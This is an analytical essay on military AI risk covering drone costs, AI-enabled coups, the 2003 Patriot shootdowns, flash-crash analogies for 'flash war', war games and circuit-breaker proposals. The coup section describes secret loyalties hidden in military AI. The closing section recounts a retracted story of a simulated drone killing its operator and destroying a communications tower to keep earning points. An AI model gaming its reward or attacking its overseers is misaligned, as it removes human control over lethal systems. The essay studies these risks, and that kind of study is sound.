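Drones are still much too expensive for Turchin's extinction scenario. Choussat (2026) prices the cheap attack drones that have changed recent wars at $500 each, 50 times Turchin's $10, and reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. At that price and loss rate, Turchin's attack on 10 billion people would cost $20 trillion even without carriers, several times what all the world's militaries spend in a year.

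Drone production has grown enormously, but much less than Turchin expected. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones. A large country could therefore build the two million drones implied by Aguirre's figures, and the supply barrier that Maas and colleagues described in 2023 is now much weaker. Turchin's model needs 10 billion drones, which is thousands of times more. He relied on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, whereas Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at around five million. At five million a year, making 10 billion would take 2,000 years.

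A sceptic in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that, three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones. He took this as a sign that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. The war in Ukraine has since shown that cheap attack drones are extremely useful, but most are larger than those in the film and have human pilots. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* (2025) describes cheap drones as accessible to states and non-state groups, which fits Scharre's prediction of more attacks better than his doubts about their scale.

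The software is closer to meeting Turchin's conditions than the price is. Scharre, in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, wrote that the technology for a fully autonomous weapon "certainly exists". He mentioned the Ukrainian company Saker, which said in 2023 that its drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks, though nobody had independently confirmed this. According to Choussat, people still pilot most small attack drones and let AI guide only the last part of the flight. A major reason is that software is still poor at telling enemies from friends on a battlefield. This slows the spread of autonomous weapons, but it would offer little protection if the machines were ordered to attack everyone, because they would not need to tell people apart.

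Radio jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine. It mostly works by cutting a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, so it does much less against a drone that makes all its decisions on board. Choussat expects physical barriers and other defences to protect particular places well but to struggle to cover whole cities. In this respect, Turchin's scenario has become more plausible, even though most drones of some types still fail.

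Range has improved mainly for larger, more expensive drones. Choussat reports that a small attack drone usually flies for about 15 minutes, far too short a time to cover 1,000 kilometres.

Armies have also come to treat large drone forces as normal, and the Pentagon is buying tens of thousands of cheap attack drones. But these are battlefield weapons, whereas Turchin had in mind a policy of using swarms as a strategic weapon that could kill civilians.

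Turchin's extinction scenario assumes that cheap robot armies arrive before advanced general-purpose AI. That order looks less likely than it did in 2018, because general-purpose AI has advanced rapidly and the $10 attack drone has not appeared. The same change makes his fourth route more relevant, since millions of drones would already exist when a capable AI arrived, and militaries are starting to put language models into the software that commands drones.

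### Soldiers who can refuse

Maas and colleagues allow that their conclusion may not hold when autonomous weapons are used for large-scale repression or genocide inside a country. An army that attacks its own population does not need to reach every continent, and the people it attacks have few defences.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the political side of this danger. Seizing power illegally has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers. In August 1991, for example, a group of Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader with a robot force might not need such cooperation.

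Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a small group could get an AI to obey it. A head of state could insist that military AI systems answer to him personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a loyalty hidden from its official users. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. In a robot force with one controller, any of these could be enough to redirect every machine.

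If an unlawful order needs 500 soldiers, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is more than 99%. Real soldiers do not decide independently, because they fear punishment and follow each other. One refusal may not stop the others, but it can delay the order or alert people outside the army. In a robot army run by one AI, only that AI could refuse, and its designers may have built it never to do so.

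One could object that this is too kind to soldiers, who have often carried out massacres when ordered to. Machines might do better. Dubber and Lazar mention Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who in 2009 proposed a design intended to make autonomous weapons more reliably ethical than human fighters. A robot that always refused unlawful orders would be better than a soldier who only sometimes refuses them. But every machine would have the same rule, and whoever controls the software could remove it from all of them at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent checks for secret loyalties and control divided among several people, as well as military AI that refuses to help with coups.

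A coup of this kind differs somewhat from a war-like state, because the controller is doing what the plotter in command wants, but either danger can lead to the other. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes power this way must trust the AI to do it, and cannot easily use people to control the AI at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has removed the people who might have stopped it.

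## The Patriot missile battery shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers can refuse a wrong attack only if they can tell it is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system indicated incoming missiles. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Software classifies each object the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

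In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, traced its automatic mode to an older system called Safeguard. The Army built Safeguard to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley wrote that the Army became complacent after the war and relied on automatic mode more than it should have.

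The Army's main task for Patriot in 2003 was again to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 60 batteries from the US and four allies. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The batteries had no orders to attack aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

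### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The software recognised such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent.

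The battery also queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, which also made the accident more likely.

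The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that it fired automatically. Scharre wrote that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator approved the launch.

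Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to fire early, and if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the crew.

### The American F-16

Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody died. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding wrote in *Machine Failing* (2024) that this happened two days after the Tornado was lost. Scharre says it happened one day after, but he also dates the Tornado's loss a day late, so both accounts point to 25 March.

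The F-16 pilot attacked the Patriot battery because it had locked on to the jet, even though it never fired. In the same way, a controller's preparations alone could provoke a neighbour.

According to Ding, pilots already feared Patriot because its radars often locked on to friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns.

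### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

On 2 April a Patriot shot down White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he returned to his aircraft carrier, killing him. Hawley explains that by then commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, because after the loss of the Tornado they wanted a second look before any launch. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

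According to Hawley, the system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Hawley believes the Patriot missile's seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing and picked up White's jet instead.

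US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, in which the launch was deliberate. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* added that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though Central Command did not explain how.

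The two accounts may be partly compatible. Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The operators may therefore have seen a false track that their own radars created while following White's jet. If so, the second battery's report did not independently confirm a missile. The official summary may also have described the order to ready the launchers as an order to launch, because that was its effect. But this is a guess, and it does not explain why the summary mentions two missiles.

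Hawley's account is more detailed, and he discussed the findings with the officer who led the Army's inquiry. He also reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. That would be an odd reason for a reprimand if the director had deliberately ordered the launch, so an unintended automatic launch is more likely, but not certain. Scharre tells the same story, but he relied partly on Hawley, so his account is not independent confirmation.

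If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown contributed to the second. The launchers were on standby but the software was still in automatic mode, so a routine order to prepare became the last step before firing. A robot force could fail the same way if its commanders grounded it after an accident but left its targeting software running. When they ordered the machines back to readiness, they would also release any attacks the software had already planned.

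### Why the crews trusted the system

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough. Scharre quotes an internal Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had taught crews to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks.

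This approach was poorly suited to a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of all alarms would be false. At one mistake in 1,000, the software would be right about 99.9% of friendly flights, but it would raise 41 false alarms, and an operator who trusted it would be wrong about more than four-fifths of all alarms.

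Some Patriot crews wondered which of the system's targets were real. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, described in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) how the system showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. A general described the job to him and his colleagues as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it hard to stay alert when nothing unusual happens, and when something does, they first have to work out what is happening. Hawley concluded that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode. By that standard, someone who has watched 50 drones for hours and approves every suggestion on the screen provides very little control.

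Automation bias probably explains less of the Tornado shootdown than the Army's criticism suggests. The crew saw a missile symbol, received no IFF reply, and had one minute to decide without a wider view of the airspace. Even a sceptical operator would have had little evidence that the symbol was wrong. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, because they would still have lacked the time and information to overrule the system.

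### Normal accidents and known faults

Scharre uses the shootdowns to support Perrow's theory of normal accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. The parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody planned for, and tight coupling means a failure spreads from part to part before anyone can step in.

Perrow's classic example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and made it shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. They took eight minutes to discover the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Engineers could have prevented each fault, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

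The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Radar interference created a false track, the batteries were in automatic mode, and an officer gave an order whose effect he did not expect. None of these alone would have brought down the jet.

The Tornado shootdown is a weaker example, because people already knew about several of the faults. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

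Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers get to test it only near the end, when major changes are expensive. He gives another example from 1991, when a timing error in Patriot's software let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

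Hawley's position lies between the two. He calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but he had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. He thinks specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error an automated system will lead to, but bad at predicting how many there will be or when. This suggests that an army with a robot force would need both early testing by the people who will use it, to find the predictable faults, and limits on the damage from faults the tests miss.

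Testing would be even harder for a controller that keeps learning. Wallach (2023) argued in *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* that such systems would need almost constant testing, because new inputs can change their behaviour. A controller that passed every test might therefore act differently months later.

### How harm grows until someone intervenes

Scharre's argument about operational risk starts from two points: complex weapons will eventually fail in unforeseen ways, and identical ones are likely to share the flaw. The harm then grows until a person stops the weapons or they run out of ammunition. A simple formula describes that growth:

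**harm = rate of engagements × time to intervention**

Here, harm means the number of wrong attacks. Scharre does not write the formula himself, but it follows from his account of damage potential. If a controller orders 20 attacks a minute on the wrong targets and its commanders need five minutes to stop it, the result is 20 × 5 = 100 wrong attacks. Stopping it in one minute would reduce the total to 20, and so would limiting it to four attacks a minute with the same five-minute delay.

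Engineers could build such a limit into the machines, whereas nobody can guarantee how quickly an officer will make sense of a confusing screen. But the limit would also slow the force's response to a real mass attack.

A five-minute delay in ordering a cease-fire is realistic. On 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. At two missiles a minute, the ship could have fired ten in five minutes. It fired only two, although it had also targeted a third jet.

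Scharre argues that people in Iraq kept the Patriot errors from becoming a series of shootdowns by regaining control once they saw something was wrong. Without them, a Patriot might have repeated the Tornado error whenever another aircraft with a faulty IFF approached on a similar path. This is plausible, but it depends on people finding out what happened. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down the F/A-18 knew for certain at the time what they had fired at. With a robot force, the time to intervention would likewise include the time reports from the scene take to reach someone who can stop the controller.

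The formula also treats all wrong attacks as equally harmful. In a crisis, a single attack on another country's warship could do more harm than a hundred attacks on empty trucks.

### The case for automation

Patriot also engaged nine missiles in Iraq. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley and Scharre count two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18%. Ding counts three incidents among 12, apparently because he includes the F-16.

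Automation can also prevent human mistakes. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking jet. Software that used the altitude data directly would not have made that mistake. Ding puts much of the blame on the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out themselves during combat.

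Hawley accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because such an attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Operators who trust the system too little and keep interfering can also be dangerous. He wants armies to assume that automated weapons will make mistakes, train crews on difficult cases and let experienced users influence the design while engineers can still change it.

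Scharre also argues that weapons can combine automation with human judgment. He points to C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its software automatically creates a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft, and an operator checks every target before the weapon fires. The zones can protect an aircraft even if the operator approves a target carelessly, and the operator may notice a problem that the software's designers did not foresee.

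If better training and procedures can prevent such accidents, the Patriot shootdowns are an argument for using automation carefully rather than avoiding it. The strength of that argument depends on how well the remedies worked.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest remedy was to take away the batteries' authority to fire. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, required batteries to get its specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Commanders could withdraw a robot force's permission to attack in the same way, but if they were really under attack, they might have to choose between a controller they did not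 trust and no defence at all.

In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. The inquiry also called for closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army changed Patriot's software and screens and added more oversight of decisions to fire. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

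Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley was less satisfied a year later, because training was not much longer than before and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The Navy had some of the same problems in 2024. In the weeks before the Gettysburg fired on the American jets, its carrier group had done little about repeated IFF faults. Investigators attributed the shootdown partly to a false belief that IFF and the data link were working properly.

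## The 2010 Flash Crash and the idea of a flash war

In 2003, only one of the aircraft that Patriot batteries mistakenly targeted fired back. If both sides had automated weapons, a mistake by one could trigger return fire within seconds, and that could trigger more. Writers on military AI call it a "flash war" when automated reactions start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes.

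### How the crash happened

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their joint findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Prices were already swinging widely that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

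Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If other programs then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded rapidly back and forth as prices fell, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. But Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the fall did not change the programs' usual trading pattern. In a summary for the LSE business blog, they explained that traders who normally absorb a temporary surplus of sellers limit how much risk they take on, and that the surplus on 6 May was too large for them.

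The E-mini lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Then sales of just 1,100 contracts pushed it down 12.75 points in about half a second, as Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of the exchange. That drop triggered an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds. Prices rebounded almost immediately after the pause, and by 2:55 the E-mini was back at its earlier level.

Some individual shares reached their lowest point after the pause. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. Halting one market therefore did not immediately protect the others. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

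### The dispute over causes

The 75,000 contracts made up only about 1.3% of those traded that day, so the size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had been "spoofing", or misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His main program's orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market, but he cancelled them at 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall.

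In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed the market's orders millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash. Orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. The data fitted the regulators' explanation, although the researchers could not rule out that some programs had reacted to Sarao's orders.

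Menkveld and Yueshen add a reason why the big sale found so few buyers. Traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying where a share is cheap and selling where it is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge explains that this stopped working just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. The fund company's program then had to rely on buyers in a single market.

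It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that published prices for a large S&P 500 fund lagged further behind the real ones as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the price feed started labelling late trades as late, and the recovery began immediately after. Traders may have returned because of the pause, because they could trust the data again, or both. If the data mattered, a pause between two robot forces might achieve little while each side still had a false picture of what the other was doing.

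### From an ambiguous contact to general fighting

Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar. The digital rights group EFF (2018) considered interactions between deployed systems the greatest risk of military AI, because nobody can fully model them in advance.

The following sequence is imaginary. North and South are two countries with a disputed sea boundary, and each has a robot force under one controller.

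1. One of North's uncrewed boats loses its steering at night and drifts across the boundary. South's controller classifies it as a probe of the country's defences.
2. South's controller sends six armed boats towards it with their targeting radars on. South's commanders would regard this as a precaution.
3. North's controller detects the radars and launches 50 drones, because drones on the ground are easy to destroy.
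4. South's controller classifies the launch as an attack, and its boats shoot down the nearest drones.
5. North's controller has permission to return fire. It sinks two boats and destroys the radar station on shore that was guiding them.
6. South's orders allow strikes on launch sites if anyone attacks its territory, and its controller now attacks launch sites along North's whole coast.

Neither controller has disobeyed an order, and each side's records would show the other side escalating. The F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot radar in 2003 was also reacting to a radar lock, so a human could take the third step too. But software could complete the next three steps before an officer has understood the first.

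The *Preventing a flash war* article argues that each move in such a sequence can be sensible on its own, just as each investor can have good reason to sell in a falling market. It also argues that human approval is unlikely to help much, because an officer with only minutes to respond to an apparent invasion would probably accept the AI's recommendation. Many human investors made the 2010 crash worse by selling as prices fell.

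The first contact could also be faked. In 2013 a false report of explosions at the White House, posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, set off another flash crash. A third country or an armed group might try something similar with false radar signals.

### A simple model

Suppose each side answers every attack with a fixed multiple of the force it received. If North's multiple is *a* and South's is *b*, then:

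**force after n full exchanges = opening force × (a × b)ⁿ**

A full exchange is one attack and one reply. The table starts with an attack by ten drones.

| North's multiple | South's multiple | Change per exchange | Size of attack after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | × 1.44 | 383 drones |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | × 0.96 | 7 drones |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | × 0.81 | 1 drone |

If each side responds with 1.2 times the force just used against it, the force grows about 38-fold in ten exchanges. At 30 seconds per exchange, this would take five minutes, about as long as an officer on the Gettysburg took to order a cease-fire.

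Whether the fighting grows or fades depends on the product of the two multiples, so one side can stop the growth alone. If North uses 1.2, South can stop the growth with any multiple below about 0.83. But the fighting may take a long time to fade. With multiples of 1.2 and 0.8, ten opening drones from North would lead to about 450 drone attacks in all, compared with 100 if both sides used 0.9.

The model assumes that each side knows how much force it has received. If both sides' sensors overcount incoming drones by 25%, a side that intends to respond with 0.9 times the force it received will actually respond with 1.125 times that force, and the fighting will grow even though both sides designed their policy to calm it.

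The model also leaves out losses. A successful attack destroys machines that could have fired back, which slows escalation, but the fear of losing them gives each side a reason to fire early. The multiples would also change in reality, because governments react differently to a sunk drone boat than to dead sailors. The model can show how small a difference separates a fight that fades from one that escalates rapidly, but not how likely either outcome is.

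### RAND's war game

Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a war game to explore these questions in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented China, the US and US allies in a future where everyone had autonomous weapons and China was the strongest power in East Asia. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at that speed too.

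An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the game's moves. Japan and the US held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the US sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Japan and the US then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.

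China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft had led to attacks on people, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

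RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. The safest combination was humans making the decisions with mostly uncrewed forces, roughly how Japan and the US played. The most dangerous was machines making them with crewed forces, closer to China's approach. But the safer combination left Japan and the US reacting to China, which largely decided when to escalate.

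This was one exploratory game, and different players might have produced a different war. The moves are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The puzzling blockade by a single destroyer did not depend on millisecond reactions, and the decision to sink the crewed submarine came only after Japan and the US had judged China's behaviour unacceptable. The game therefore supports the claim that machines can make a crisis harder to control, but only weakly supports the idea that a war could break out within minutes.

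Newer studies do not fill this gap. In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes crisis games it ran as a randomised experiment in early 2023. All the players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival's military AI. This is a stronger design than a single game, but it tests how people behave when they are unsure about machines, not how machines respond to each other. League and Dawson (2026) did use AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and found that they escalated to nuclear use only after one side received an explicit objective. However, these players were language models, and there were only a few trial games.

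### Where the comparison with markets fails

An exchange can halt every trader at once and cancel trades afterwards. Two enemies have no shared authority that can stop them both, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Markets also tend to recover because somebody will want to buy a sound company's shares at one cent, whereas destroyed ships and dead crews give both sides reasons to keep fighting.

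Other differences make a flash war less likely. A boat travelling at 40 knots needs 45 minutes to cover 30 nautical miles, so commanders may have time to recall it if communication links still work. Escalation within seconds is more plausible where attacks happen faster than people can decide how to respond, as in cyber operations, electronic warfare and fighting at very short range. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article notes that defenders against cyber and electronic attacks have little choice but to let machines respond alone, because waiting for a human would cause critical delays.

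Machines also run out of ammunition. Suppose North and South each have 1,000 one-way drones, and each replies to an attack with 1.2 times as many drones as the other side just sent. If North opens with ten drones, South will run out during its tenth reply, when North has about 150 left. The exchange then ends, but by that point the two sides have used more than nine-tenths of their drones, and both governments may have committed their other forces.

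In a flash war, the records would also be worse than they were in 2010. Aldrich and colleagues had data on every order but no access to the trading programs' designs, and almost six years later they could not settle what had caused the crash. A government under attack would have only its own side's records and perhaps a few minutes to work out what had happened.

### Safeguards between enemies

*Preventing a flash war* proposes a circuit breaker for battlefields. Software would measure escalation using factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the combined measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons on all sides would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. An international treaty would require every country to install the circuit breaker.

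An aggressor could exploit a circuit breaker by staying just below its threshold, or by seizing an objective and benefiting from the pause. The article suggests measuring subtler forms of aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion, but accepts that defenders might still lose some ground. Checking compliance would be even harder, because a country could remove the circuit breaker from its software after inspectors had left. The article cites the international ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but inspectors enforcing that ban can look for physical evidence such as chemicals and factories.

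A pause must also reach every machine. A single autonomous weapon that no longer responds to commands, which Scharre compares to a "mad guard dog", could restart the fighting after both controllers had stopped.

Delays before retaliation require less of an enemy. A government could let its controller shoot down incoming missiles immediately but make it wait 20 minutes, or for human approval, before attacking the launch site. In the model, only attacks on the other side count towards the multiple, so a force could defend itself at machine speed with a multiple close to zero. The RAND game gives this a little support because China did not respond to the autonomous missile defences. The main military objection is that waiting allows the enemy to launch again, which would matter most to a country whose own launchers might not survive 20 minutes.

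A government that insists on automatic return fire can limit its size. A rule might allow no more than eight drones for every ten that attack, and no more than 30 in an hour without a new order. The hourly cap works even if the sensors miscount. Without it, a controller that mistook ten drones for 50 could send 40 and still be following the rule.

Hotlines can help with the kind of error that starts the imagined clash, since North could tell South that its boat had broken down. But if a call takes ten minutes to arrange and the fighting lasts five, the call comes too late, so hotlines depend on the delays. They also require officers who know what their own controller is doing. South would need a reason to believe the call, because an attacker could tell the same story.

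Some of these measures may be worthwhile even without an agreement. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about uncrewed vehicles in a confrontation with China. The experts concluded that the US and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused them or broke its promise to follow them (Breaking Defense, 2024). The existing rules of the road at sea and in the air are ambiguous for uncrewed vehicles or do not apply to them. Clear rules for keeping a distance would prevent some ambiguous encounters.

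The simple model partly supports this conclusion, because restraint by one side can be enough to make the fighting fade. But restraint can also put a side at a disadvantage, as it did in RAND's game, where the players who kept humans in charge lost the initiative. Planning for such trade-offs is at an early stage. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant in a workshop at the Center for a New American Security suggested afterwards that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than in all the time before it.

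## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

Pauses and human approval can stop a flash war only if each controller accepts them. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London that a simulated drone had attacked its operator because the operator refused it permission to strike. He soon admitted that no such simulation had taken place, but the story is still useful for examining why a machine might resist human control.

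Robinson and Bridgewater reported Hamilton's talk for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused a strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator and, when the trainers took away points for that, destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

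On 2 June the Society added a correction, which Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* reproduces. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force would not need to run it "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) had no details of who devised the thought experiment.

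According to Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the simulation happened and said that people had probably taken Hamilton's comments out of context. Missing context is a weak explanation, because the Society quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation". More likely, he told a hypothetical story as if it were real. Channel 4 News pointed out that outsiders cannot check every simulation the US military has run, but that the only source for this one seemed to have withdrawn the claim.

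### How the error spread

The Society posted its summary on 26 May, and it attracted little attention for five days. On 31 May people began sharing screenshots of it on social media, and Sandboxx reports that many posts did not mention that the drone was simulated. News outlets around the world reported the story the next day. Vice wrote in its headline that an AI-controlled drone "Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test", and the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

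Some headlines in the Balkans went further and presented the killing as a real event, according to SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* Vice changed its headline after the correction, according to Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023). But an Asia Times article that June still opened with "a startling simulation", and only later mentioned that Hamilton had stressed it was hypothetical.

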